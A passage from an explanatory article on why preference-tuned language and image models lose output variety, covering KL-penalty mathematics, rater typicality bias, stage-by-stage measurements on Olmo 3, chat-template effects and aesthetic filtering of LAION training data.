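| 90% and 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 99.9999% and 0.0001% | 0.69 | 6.21 |

As one-liners disappear, forward KL grows without limit and reverse KL levels off at ln 2. Missing one-liners add nothing to the reverse KL sum, but their probability moves to puns, which adds a limited penalty. *TMPO* (2026), which proposes a tuning method for image diffusion models, therefore slightly overstates the case when it concludes that reverse KL lets a model collapse onto one mode without penalty.

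*TMPO* also uses Pinsker's inequality. If the forward KL between model and target is below δ, no output's probability can differ from its target by more than √(δ/2). With a KL of 0.02, for example, the difference is at most 0.1. But the inequality also holds for reverse KL, so a small divergence in either direction guarantees that the model is close to its target. That protects variety only if the target is varied.

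The textbook contrast between mode seeking and mode covering comes from models too simple to match the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks. The curve must either sit on one peak or stretch across both. A large neural network isn't limited in this way. In simulations by GX-Chen and colleagues, a flexible model reached a complicated target whichever KL it minimised. The researchers therefore examine the target itself, and show that maximising the standard objective is the same as minimising the reverse KL between the model and π*. If π* puts nearly all its probability on puns, a model that tells only puns has solved its training problem correctly.

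Unequal rewards can make the target narrow, but it can also be narrow when all good answers earn the same reward, as in mathematics and coding tasks that give 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. The exponential terms then cancel, so any two correct answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If the reference model gives one correct solution fifteen times as often as another, so does the perfectly tuned model. Tuning therefore preserves an existing imbalance among correct answers, and developers can't bring out the rare ones by relaxing the penalty.

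When the better answer is the rarer one, β determines which of the two the tuned model favors. In one of the paper's simulations, two answers had rewards of 1.0 and 0.75, and the better one was about 6.7 times rarer in the reference model. The formula predicts that the two should be equally likely at β ≈ 0.13. In the simulation, the common answer was more likely at 0.15 and the rare one at 0.10. Developers who wanted the model to produce both answers would have to find the value of β that balances them, which differs for every pair of answers.

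Some developers penalise forward KL instead, hoping for broader coverage. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this changes the optimal probability of an answer to β × π_ref / (Λ − r), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the two styles of joke at β = 0.05, the formula gives about 89% puns, compared with 98% under the usual penalty. At β = 0.001, it gives 99.75%. The direction of the penalty therefore matters, but a weak penalty allows collapse in either direction.

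However, training doesn't always reach the optimum. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) found that training with reverse KL can move most of a model's probability to a few of the target's categories within a few steps, even when the model can represent the target exactly. A model may therefore be narrower than its target if developers stop training early.

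Developers may also be optimising a different objective from the one they write down. There are far too many possible answers to calculate the KL penalty exactly, so software estimates it from sampled answers. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examined four ways of doing this and found that only one pushes the model in the right direction on average. Another has no average effect, so in theory it amounts to training without a penalty. The version popularised by GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against others to the same request, doesn't optimise the intended reverse KL objective. GX-Chen and colleagues cite work suggesting that it may estimate the forward KL by accident. Shah and colleagues tested accuracy in mathematics and science, so their experiments don't show how these errors affect variety. Even so, the errors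 make it unsafe to predict a product's variety from its published β.

### Does the target or the training process cause the collapse?

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2. Both answers earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They repeated the training with different values of β and different random seeds. All but one of the runs with ordinary training collapsed onto a single number. Most settled on 1, which the untuned model already preferred.

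The formula for π* explains only part of this, so the training process must also contribute. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the original ratio between 1s and 2s, so a model that started with some of each should still produce some of each. And if a run settles on 2, it ends up on the answer that is less likely under the optimum.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it could. The expected reward multiplies each outcome's reward by its current probability, so an outcome that the model already produces often gets a larger update. For a simplified model that chooses directly among outcomes, they show that

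rate of change of ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an outcome's probability and a, its advantage, is its reward minus the model's current average reward. Suppose that a model produces puns 40% of the time, one-liners 30% and failed jokes 30%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.7, so puns and one-liners both have an advantage of 0.3. But the update is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for puns and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for one-liners. Puns pull further ahead, which makes their next update larger still.

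The equation in Sinha and colleagues' paper supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal. As failed jokes disappear, the average reward approaches 1 and both advantages shrink towards zero. The gap between puns and one-liners therefore widens more and more slowly, and a finite training run could stop well short of complete collapse. If every output had the same reward from the start, all the advantages would be zero and the probabilities wouldn't change.

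Sinha and colleagues' argument is also strongest when there is no KL penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, had already observed that maximising reward alone turns a language model into a degenerate distribution. With a penalty, the reward in the equation becomes r − β ln(π / π_ref), which falls as an outcome becomes more common, so the most common outcome eventually loses its advantage. Sinha and colleagues accept that the penalty pushes against collapse, but they say it needs careful tuning. Training without a penalty is also common enough to matter. The final round for Olmo 3 Think, for example, had none.

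*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025), which appeared some months earlier, in November 2025, takes the opposite position, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Juneja, Nathani and Wang work with models that check the steps of mathematical reasoning. They infer this from a proof that the optimum under the penalty gives some probability to every output that had some under the reference model. The exponential in the formula is always positive, so it can't turn a positive probability into zero.

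The proof is correct, but it doesn't address how unevenly a model spreads its probability, and mode collapse as users experience it depends on that. Dry one-liners are still possible at both 55 to 1 and 10⁴³ to 1, but about two users in a hundred would see one at the first ratio and nobody ever would at the second. Juneja and colleagues themselves remark that the optimum concentrates near the highest-scoring outputs as the penalty coefficient approaches zero.

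The two accounts of collapse are compatible, because a low β or a skewed reference model can make the target narrow, and the feedback in training can make a model narrower than its target. The two causes call for different repairs. GX-Chen and colleagues change the target by raising the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives, just enough to make all good answers equally likely. With this change, many runs of the number experiment produced 1s and 2s about equally often.

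The results were weaker for chat, where they tuned another small Qwen model on real users' requests and tested it on creative questions. Ordinary GRPO reduced an embedding-based diversity score from 0.220 to 0.193, and the repaired versions scored no higher, at 0.186 and 0.193. The better repaired version did score 4.6 on a count of answers that differed in substance, compared with 4.0 for the untuned model.

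Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by how often its outcome appears in the current batch. If eight jokes in ten are puns, each pun's reward is divided by 0.8 and each one-liner's by 0.2, so both styles receive the same total credit. In theory, the model then produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards, so scores of 1.2 and 1.0 would give a 55% to 45% split. On a simulated grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO ended up in one of them, and the modified version found all four. The method requires software to identify outputs that count as the same outcome, which is much easier for grid positions than for poems.

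### Raters prefer what is typical

So far we have assumed no particular source for the reward gaps. If they were random, tuning would still narrow a model, but different models would settle on different outputs. Zhang and colleagues argue that the gaps have a consistent direction because raters tend to prefer familiar text. They call this typicality bias and draw on several findings from psychology, including that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

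To put this into the mathematics, Zhang and colleagues use the base model as a gauge of typicality, since it has learned which texts are common. They split the reward into two parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α × ln π_ref(y | x)

The first part is the answer's real usefulness. The second is a bonus for being typical, and α sets its size. (The full equation also has a noise term that depends only on the request and cancels out.) Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

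π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r_true(x, y) / β) × exp((α / β) × ln π_ref(y | x))

The last factor is simply π_ref raised to the power α/β, so the two factors that contain π_ref combine:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally useful, the middle term is the same for all of them, and only the power can change their relative probabilities. Without typicality bias, γ is 1 and the answers keep their original proportions. Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, which makes the common answers more likely and the rare ones less likely.

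Suppose a base model writes in four equally good styles, 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the time. If α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, then γ = 3. Cubing the four shares gives 0.125, 0.027, 0.0034 and 0.0001, and scaling these to add to 1 gives about 80%, 17%, 2% and 0.1%. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of γ. Its last column is one divided by the chance that two outputs share a style.

| γ | Style 1 | Style 2 | Style 3 | Style 4 | Effective number of styles |
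|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 68% | 25% | 6% | 0.7% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 80% | 17% | 2% | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 93% | 7% | 0.2% | 0.001% | 1.2 |

In this example, the fourth style falls from one output in twenty to fewer than one in a thousand because it was already uncommon, even though nobody thinks it is worse than the first. The values of α and β are illustrative and do not come from any real model.

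To check whether α is positive in practice, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public set of answers that people rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings and tested whether raters gave higher helpfulness ratings to the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of a higher helpfulness rating. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α was between 0.46 and 0.49.

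This is good evidence that raters favour typical answers, but it doesn't show why. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, and the more predictable one may be easier to use. In that case, some of the effect measured as α should be counted in r_true.

Zhang and colleagues also tested five base models on four more preference data sets, using 2,500 pairs from each. The models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. These comparisons didn't control for correctness, so better answers could account for part of the excess. GPT-4 made the judgements in one of the sets, so the bias there may not be human.

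The measured α also cannot go straight into the formula for γ, because the researchers estimated it from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to 0.0057 for the whole answer. With β = 0.05, γ would be only about 1.1, a mild sharpening. With β = 0.001, it would be about 6.7, which is severe. The HelpSteer result is therefore much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

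Typicality bias could still help explain why models from different companies resemble each other. If two base models have learned from much of the same web text, they probably share many of their most common answers, and raters who favour typical answers will push both models towards them. Zhang and colleagues add that a perfect reward model wouldn't help, because it would reproduce the raters' bias. They propose changing the prompt rather than the training.

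### Raters judge one output at a time

Even raters with no bias towards the familiar could produce a narrow model, because they are asked to choose the better of two pictures and never to choose between whole collections.

The user who missed DALL-E 2's variety compared this to a wall of televisions in an electronics shop. Manufacturers set the screens to be as bright and vivid as possible, because a restrained picture looks dull beside a vivid one. A shopper may choose the vivid set without wanting every film to look that way. Similarly, raters may pick the more detailed and colourful picture in each pair, and the tuned model then makes every picture detailed and colourful.

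At the optimum, a slight preference among raters can greatly change what the model produces. Suppose that 2% of waterfall photographs include a rainbow and that the base model reproduces this rate. In a side-by-side comparison, 55% of raters prefer the picture with the rainbow, which again corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. With β = 0.05, rainbows become 55 times as common relative to plain waterfalls and appear in about 53% of the tuned model's pictures. Each rater's judgement was reasonable, but someone looking through a hundred of these pictures would see far too many rainbows.

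A reward model that scores one picture at a time cannot represent that reaction. The expected reward is the sum of each kind of picture's share multiplied by its score. Raising the share of rainbows from 2% to 3% therefore adds as much as raising it from 98% to 99%, whereas someone choosing pictures for an exhibition would value the first rainbow more than the ninetieth. Only the KL penalty in the objective limits the share of rainbows, and its purpose is to keep the model near the reference, whether or not the reference is varied.

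The television comparison is only an analogy, so it doesn't show how much variety people would choose if asked. Some users would always want the vivid picture, especially if they make only one. The mathematical point is more secure because it follows from the form of the objective, regardless of what raters like.

### One reward for many tastes

Reward models also have to combine the judgements of people who disagree. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from earlier projects with trained raters. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness and some from differences in taste, and a single score per answer can't separate the two.

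Suppose 80% of raters always prefer glossy portraits and 20% always prefer matte ones. A reward model that fits these choices perfectly scores glossy portraits higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. If an image generator starts out making both equally often and the penalty weight β is 0.05, the optimally tuned version makes 4²⁰, or about a trillion, glossy portraits for every matte one. Xiao and colleagues show that without the penalty, a model that maximises reward will always give the answer most raters prefer, even if they split 51% to 49%.

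The winner can also be something that nobody likes best. For example, three equal groups of raters might favour woodcuts, watercolours and collage respectively, but all put a pleasant digital painting second. The painting beats each rival in two-thirds of comparisons, because only one group prefers that rival. Its reward is therefore higher by ln 2, and at β = 0.05 the optimum makes it about a million times as likely as any of the others. A bland house style could arise in this way even if every rater prefers something more distinctive.

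The reference model also distorts the result. Xiao and colleagues use the example of a request for a drink, with coffee and tea as the two answers. If the reference model suggests coffee 90% of the time and 70% of raters prefer tea, the tuned model still suggests coffee 79% of the time, even at β = 1, because the formula multiplies the two sets of proportions (0.9 × 0.3 for coffee and 0.1 × 0.7 for tea). In their experiments, reference models often strongly favoured one of two sampled answers. This may be partly due to differences in length, since a longer answer has more steps and so usually a much lower total probability.

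They call the extreme case preference collapse, and a perfect reward model doesn't prevent it. Their alternative replaces the pull towards the reference model with a bonus for spreading probability, so that the model's outputs are divided in the same proportions as the raters' preferences. The simplest version made one small model produce almost pure nonsense, apparently because the bonus also spread probability over meaningless strings of tokens, which make up most of the possible ones. A version that kept the pull for improbable text brought the output 29% to 41% closer to the reward model's preferences than standard tuning did. The reference model therefore keeps the text coherent but also passes on its own biases, and these effects are hard to separate.

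Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a model tuned to a single reward must fall short of what a minority group wants, by an amount that grows as the group's tastes become more distinctive and its share of the raters shrinks. In a test with GPT-2, an early language model, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. The tuned model wrote positive reviews but did not keep them short.

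They then trained reward models on mixed preferences from two groups of raters simulated by GPT-4. The reward model correctly predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time when the groups were the same size, but only 42% of the time, worse than guessing, when the first group was ten times as large. Simulated groups with sharply opposed instructions probably differ more neatly than real people do, so these figures show that the effect exists, but not how strong it is in commercial preference data.

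Chakraborty and colleagues' solution is to learn a separate reward for each group, then tune the model to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off. In the film test, this produced reviews that were both positive and short, which satisfied both groups, but the model still had one style. When tastes are incompatible, as with glossy and matte portraits, one picture can't satisfy everybody, so the model would have to produce different pictures for different people.

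## Which training stage removes the variety, and how much of the loss is wanted?

A base model usually goes through several stages of training, including preference tuning, before it becomes a chatbot. Researchers measure how much variety each stage removes by comparing the model before and after it. An influential early study attributed the loss to reinforcement learning. The most detailed comparison so far found that supervised fine-tuning often removes more, and that some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes.

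### Early studies blamed different stages

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, fine-tuned a LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, then trained it further with reinforcement learning against a reward model. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from each version. After reinforcement learning, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, which the researchers took as evidence of a house style.

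They also used the same reward model only to pick the best of 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model. Across different posts, these picks were at least as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary summaries, so the reward model's scoring can't explain the house style on its own. A stronger KL penalty, which should have kept the model closer to its more varied starting point, reduced variety further.

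Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference between the two versions on general instructions, perhaps because their measures suit short texts. Their main comparison also started from a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so it couldn't show how much variety that stage removed.

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured the spread of next-token probabilities separately from the variety of finished outputs at each step in a controlled series of models. It found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based tuning affect the two differently. This is one reason a test of next-token probabilities may not show how varied a model's stories or poems are.

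*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024), a Harvard study, compared models with people. It used a task in which people had chosen, from 88 colour chips, the one they associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". Each person had answered twice for every word, so the researchers could separate disagreement between people from one person's inconsistency. They then used ten open models to simulate populations of individuals.

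*Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (2025) found that no model's colour associations varied as much as people's. Its summary reports that versions tuned to human or AI preferences were about as uniform as their counterparts without that tuning, or more so. Google's Gemma models were an exception when the researchers raised the temperature. In a second task, about which animals or politicians are most alike, only a few models without preference tuning reached the human level.

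Supervised fine-tuning looked worse in work on reasoning. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) found that as fine-tuning continued, models became more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Reinforcement learning afterwards did not restore what they had lost.

These studies used different models, tasks and starting points, so their findings could all be correct for their own cases. A better test would follow one base model through every stage and measure the same things after each one.

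### Following one model through every stage

Karouzos and colleagues did this with Olmo 3. They tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested opinions. For most tasks they used 500 prompts and sampled 16 outputs per prompt. Their main measure of variety was the average cosine distance between the embeddings of those 16 outputs.

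The versions belong to three lines of training that start from the same base model. Models in the Think line write out their reasoning before answering, while those in the Instruct line answer directly. Both lines go through the same three training stages but with different data. The six RL-Zero versions skip the first two and go straight to reinforcement learning.

The table shows the change at each stage in percentage points of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

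| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, supervised fine-tuning accounted for the whole net loss of variety. In the Instruct line, DPO (the preference-tuning step) removed a further 23 points. Since both lines use the same methods, the method alone can't determine which stage causes the loss. A stage can remove only the variety that earlier stages have left, and Think had little left when it reached DPO, so its small loss there doesn't show that DPO is harmless.

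For the kinds of request where people complain about a house style, supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss of variety in both lines. Instruct's large DPO losses came mostly from summaries, mathematics, factual questions and predicting what code will do. On stories, DPO removed 9 points and supervised fine-tuning removed 49. Averaged over the four most open-ended tasks (stories, general instructions, contested opinions and real users' requests), DPO removed about 9 points and supervised fine-tuning about 56.

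RL-Zero's 93% is high, but these models also kept many of the base model's weaknesses. The main RL-Zero versions solved 50% to 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. The mathematics and code versions also learned from rewards that a program could check, so they are weak evidence about reinforcement learning on people's preferences.

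### Imitating other models

Karouzos and colleagues suspect that Think lost so much variety at the first stage because its examples came from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. If the teachers' outputs already lack variety, a student that imitates them well will produce outputs that lack it too.

Suppose two teacher models each produce one coffee joke 90% of the time, the joke is different for each model, and every other joke is too rare to matter. A student model that perfectly imitates an equal mix of their answers produces each of the two common jokes 45% of the time. Two users then get the same joke about 41% of the time, and the effective number of jokes is about 2.5. With ten teachers that each had a different most common joke, the effective number would be about 12. If all ten had the same most common joke, it would be only 1.2. Adding teachers increases variety only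 if their answers differ, and models from different companies often give similar answers.

The results fit this explanation. After supervised fine-tuning, Instruct was more varied than Think on 13 of the 15 tasks, though on one of those the difference was tiny. But the design can't show that the number of teachers was responsible, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model after its own supervised fine-tuning, rather than from the base model. Variety had fallen to 38% of the base model's level by then, and the second round of fine-tuning brought it back up to 62%. The −38 for Instruct in the table therefore combines a collapse with a partial recovery, and retraining on other fresh data might also have produced some recovery.

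The two sets of examples differ in more than their teachers. The Instruct data include calls to software tools and leave out the written reasoning. The paper names GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 as teachers for this set, all from OpenAI, so they may not differ much. To isolate the effect, someone would have to train the same base model on the same requests and change only the number of teachers.

Even if the explanation is right, a broader set of teachers may not be enough to preserve variety. Instruct was more varied than Think after supervised fine-tuning but slightly less varied after the later stages. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when and how sharply variety disappears, but perhaps not how much is left at the end.

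*Learning by Surprise* (2024) also supports the idea that the source of the examples matters. Researchers repeatedly fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on AI-written documents, and the variety of its language kept falling. It did not fall when they used only human-written documents. This repeated training on model output is harsher than a single round of imitation.

Skobelev and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning narrows a model's output whatever the data. They found that adding more examples from a varied target population brought the model's rate of repetition closer to that population's. Fine-tuning can therefore widen a model's output when the examples are varied enough, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the method itself causes collapse.

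### The chat format as a cue

Before a chatbot receives a user's message, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's reply should start. Fine-tuning examples usually have the same wrapping.

*The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested five tuned models on the same requests with and without the chat template. Across nine tasks, the output was more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. On one set of short stories to complete, the average cosine distance between Llama 3's answers doubled from 0.19 with the template to 0.38 without it. When asked 1,024 times for a random news item, one model wrote mostly science stories with the template, but also covered sport, health and politics without it.

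The exact markers seem to matter less than the overall layout. Replacing them with meaningless markers or the plain words "user" and "assistant" helped only a little. Yun and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate the conversational layout with the answers they saw during fine-tuning. The template also concentrated the next-token probabilities early in the answer, so the model settled on a direction sooner.

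Dropping the template makes a model less likely to do what it was asked. A small Llama model that Yun and colleagues had fine-tuned with the template solved 39% of GSM8K math problems with it and 24% without it. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow instructions about their form, fell from 31% to 16%. Some of the extra variety may therefore come from answers that are wrong or ignore instructions.

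Fine-tuning the same model on plain text from the start gave a better trade-off. The resulting model wrote more varied stories than the version that used the template throughout, with an average distance of 0.53 compared with 0.42, and scored slightly higher on GSM8K and IFEval. However, it was worse at writing code and recommended a narrower range of books.

Karouzos and colleagues tested a different part of the format by preventing Think from writing out its reasoning. On most tasks this barely changed the variety of the final answers, while accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18 points. They concluded that the narrowing comes from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than from the format. Summaries of Reddit posts were a partial exception. The average distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, but quality fell sharply. An AI judge preferred Think's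 summaries to the reference summaries 12.5% of the time, down from 38%.

The two findings are compatible if the tuned model produces a narrow range of outputs for requests that look like chat and a wider range for other text. In that case, some of the variety that seems lost is still in the model but rarely appears in normal use.

### More varied words, more similar stories

Karouzos and colleagues also counted the distinct words and short phrases in each set of outputs, adjusted for length. On story prompts, this vocabulary score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Sixteen stories might share almost no phrases but all follow a lonely lighthouse keeper who finds a letter.

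The sampling temperature explains part of the rise in vocabulary. The researchers ran every model at 0.6 to keep the comparison fair, but the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0, where its vocabulary score was 0.36. The pattern was strongest for stories and other open-ended requests, while on two of the three mathematics tasks Think's scores for both vocabulary and meaning fell. Still, a company that checks its generator only for repeated phrases could conclude that tuning had made the stories more varied.

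A third measure used another model to judge whether sentences from different outputs contradict each other. Think's stories contradicted one another nearly as often as the base model's, and Instruct's did so somewhat less often. This could mean the plots still differ, but a change in a character's age or hometown would also count as a contradiction.

The effective number of different stories per prompt, measured by the Vendi score, fell from 6.9 out of a possible 16 to about 2.6 in both the Think and Instruct lines. But the AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety on this task but won only about half of its comparisons.

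The win rates show that the tuned models write better stories than a raw base model, but not that the whole loss of variety was necessary. The base model is easy to beat because it may not write a proper story at all. After supervised fine-tuning alone, Instruct already won 93% of its comparisons with 3.2 effective stories, and Think won 97% with 2.9. The later stages reduced variety further, when the win rates had little room left to rise. The judge also compared only two stories at a time, so it couldn't penalise a model for writing nearly the same good story sixteen times.

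### How much of the loss is the removal of mistakes?

A base model's sixteen answers to a mathematics problem may differ because ten of them are wrong, each in a different way. If tuning removes those errors, measured variety falls but the answers improve. For tasks where a program can check the answer, Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measured variety among the correct outputs only.

The next table does this for the base model and the final Instruct model. Its last column shows how much of the overall drop in average distance remains when only correct outputs count.

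| Task | What counts as correct | All outputs | Correct outputs only | Share of the drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follows instructions about form | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | Right answer to a school mathematics problem | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | Short program that passes its tests | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | Short program that passes its tests | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

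On IFEval, nearly all the narrowing took place among answers that were already acceptable. On MBPP, more than a third of the drop came from removing programs that didn't work. Think's results were similar, with 95% of the drop remaining after filtering on IFEval and 65% on MBPP. The paper's text gives 83% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP. The IFEval figure is somewhat lower than the paper's published averages imply, and the MBPP figure matches the share that filtering removes rather than the share that remains.

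The HumanEval result is less certain because the paper gives two success rates for the base model, 18% alongside these scores and 1.6% in its general results for code. Measuring variety among correct programs requires at least two for the same problem, so if the lower rate is right, the base model's score can come from at most about 20 of the 164 problems.

Losing variety among correct answers can be a practical problem even in mathematics, where one way to improve accuracy is to sample 16 solutions and take the most common answer. On GSM8K this raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but Think's by only 0.4 points. Think had less room to improve because it was already right 93% of the time, but near-identical attempts also give little independent evidence about which answer is right.

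*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that tuning can increase useful variety. The researchers wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that specify the input but not what the program should do with it. They took 32 programs per task from Llama models and from versions of them post-trained in various ways. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and counted two valid programs as different if they gave different results.

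Preference-tuned models scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on this combined measure than versions with only supervised fine-tuning. Among valid programs alone, they scored 1.31 standard deviations lower, because more of their programs did the same thing. Both results can hold because a model that writes more valid programs can offer more distinct ones despite the repetition. For example, a model that writes 28 valid programs out of 32, half of them duplicates, still offers 14 useful choices, compared with 8 from a model that writes only 8 valid programs, all different.

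As the paper prints the formula, however, the combined measure counts a valid program and a broken one as a different pair. A model that wrote 16 copies of one working program and 16 broken ones would score about 0.52 out of 1, despite producing only one useful program. The result for valid programs alone avoids this problem, and it is consistent with Karouzos and colleagues' finding that tuning narrows the acceptable outputs too.

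### Why style has no correct answers

Researchers can test whether a program works by running it, but they have no such test for whether a story should be wistful or a portrait matte. To separate wanted from unwanted losses of style, they must first decide which outputs were good enough to keep.

IFEval's program can confirm that an answer has the right number of paragraphs, but the paragraphs may still be dull or confused. Some of the loss of variety that remains among answers that pass the test could therefore come from removing bad writing.

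For creative writing, Shypula and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini score the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair. They then multiplied the two quality scores by one minus the similarity. Preference-tuned models were far less varied than those with only supervised fine-tuning when quality was left out, but they scored higher when it was included.

A made-up example shows how much this depends on the judge. Suppose two unusual stories have a similarity of 0.2 and a quality of 0.4 each. Their score is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.13. Two polished stories with a similarity of 0.7 and a quality of 0.9 each score 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 0.24, so the more uniform pair scores higher. If a different judge rated the unusual stories at 0.6 each, their score would rise to about 0.29, above that of the polished pair.

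If the judge shares the raters' preference for typical text, the calculation is circular. Tuning makes unusual stories rarer because raters score them lower, and the judge also rates their quality low, so their disappearance looks like an improvement. A judge without that bias might count the same change as a loss.

Researchers can avoid relying on a judge's taste by comparing a model's outputs with a varied human source. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) compared models' outputs with the range of views in the available training data. It found that models wrote only positive reviews of books that had divided readers. It also found that narrowing could be useful in programming, where models produced efficient code more often.

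Contested questions also have no agreed answer. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes political and moral questions, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety. The embedding measure can't show how much of the lost variety was incoherent text and how much was views that some people hold. Similarly, the judge in the story comparison chose between individual tuned and base stories, but nobody checked whether readers would have enjoyed any of the kinds of story that disappeared.

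## Why do image generators settle on one look?

Many AI images share an easily recognised look, with bright colours, smooth skin, dense detail on the subject and a softly blurred background. In *Midjourney Distilled*, Disley (2024) describes the dominant version as "ultra-realistic game-engine rendering". Its subjects are realistic but clearly computer-made, and the studio-style lighting often doesn't suit the scene.

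Any image generator needs some default style. A prompt such as "a portrait of a fisherman" leaves the light, the palette and the lens open, and as Disley points out, the model chooses them for the user. That doesn't explain why so many generators make the same choices. Developers filter and select training pictures, tune the model against a reward, strengthen the effect of the prompt and compress the model to make it run faster. Each of these steps can narrow the output, but researchers have measured the effects of some much better than others.

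### Selecting the training pictures

LAION, a non-profit, collected links to 5.86 billion captioned pictures from the web. It then used a model, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, to score how attractive the pictures were. About 1.2 billion pictures with English captions scored at least 4.5, and about 625,000 scored at least 6.5. Stability AI pretrained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on the aesthetic data set, and researchers often fine-tune image models on the 6.5 group.

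In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) tested the predictor on 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia. The table shows how many would pass the stricter threshold.

| Style or artist | Works | Scoring at least 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | 10,733 | 634 |
| Impressionism | 13,060 | 646 |
| Cubism | 2,235 | 12 |
| Pop Art | 1,483 | 2 |
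| Abstract Expressionism | 2,782 | 0 |
| Édouard Cortès | 214 | 208 |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 1 |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 0 |

WikiArt has about five realist works for every Cubist one. Filtering at 6.5 would raise that ratio to 53 to one. The filtered set would still contain a few Cubist pictures, but they would have little influence on what a model trained on it draws by default.

The ratings used to train the predictor came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts, and Taylor and colleagues argue that its scores reflect those raters' tastes. They also used the predictor to score pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and none of the 6,191 from the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania reached 6. This may be partly because the predictor gives low scores to photographs of objects, since only one of 37,709 pictures of European sculpture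 and decorative arts reached 6.5.

The audit measured what the filter keeps but did not compare generators trained with and without it, so the filter's effect on their default style is plausible but unmeasured. It is also hard to know how far the finding applies to newer products. Stability AI, for example, mentions only synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data" in its description of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

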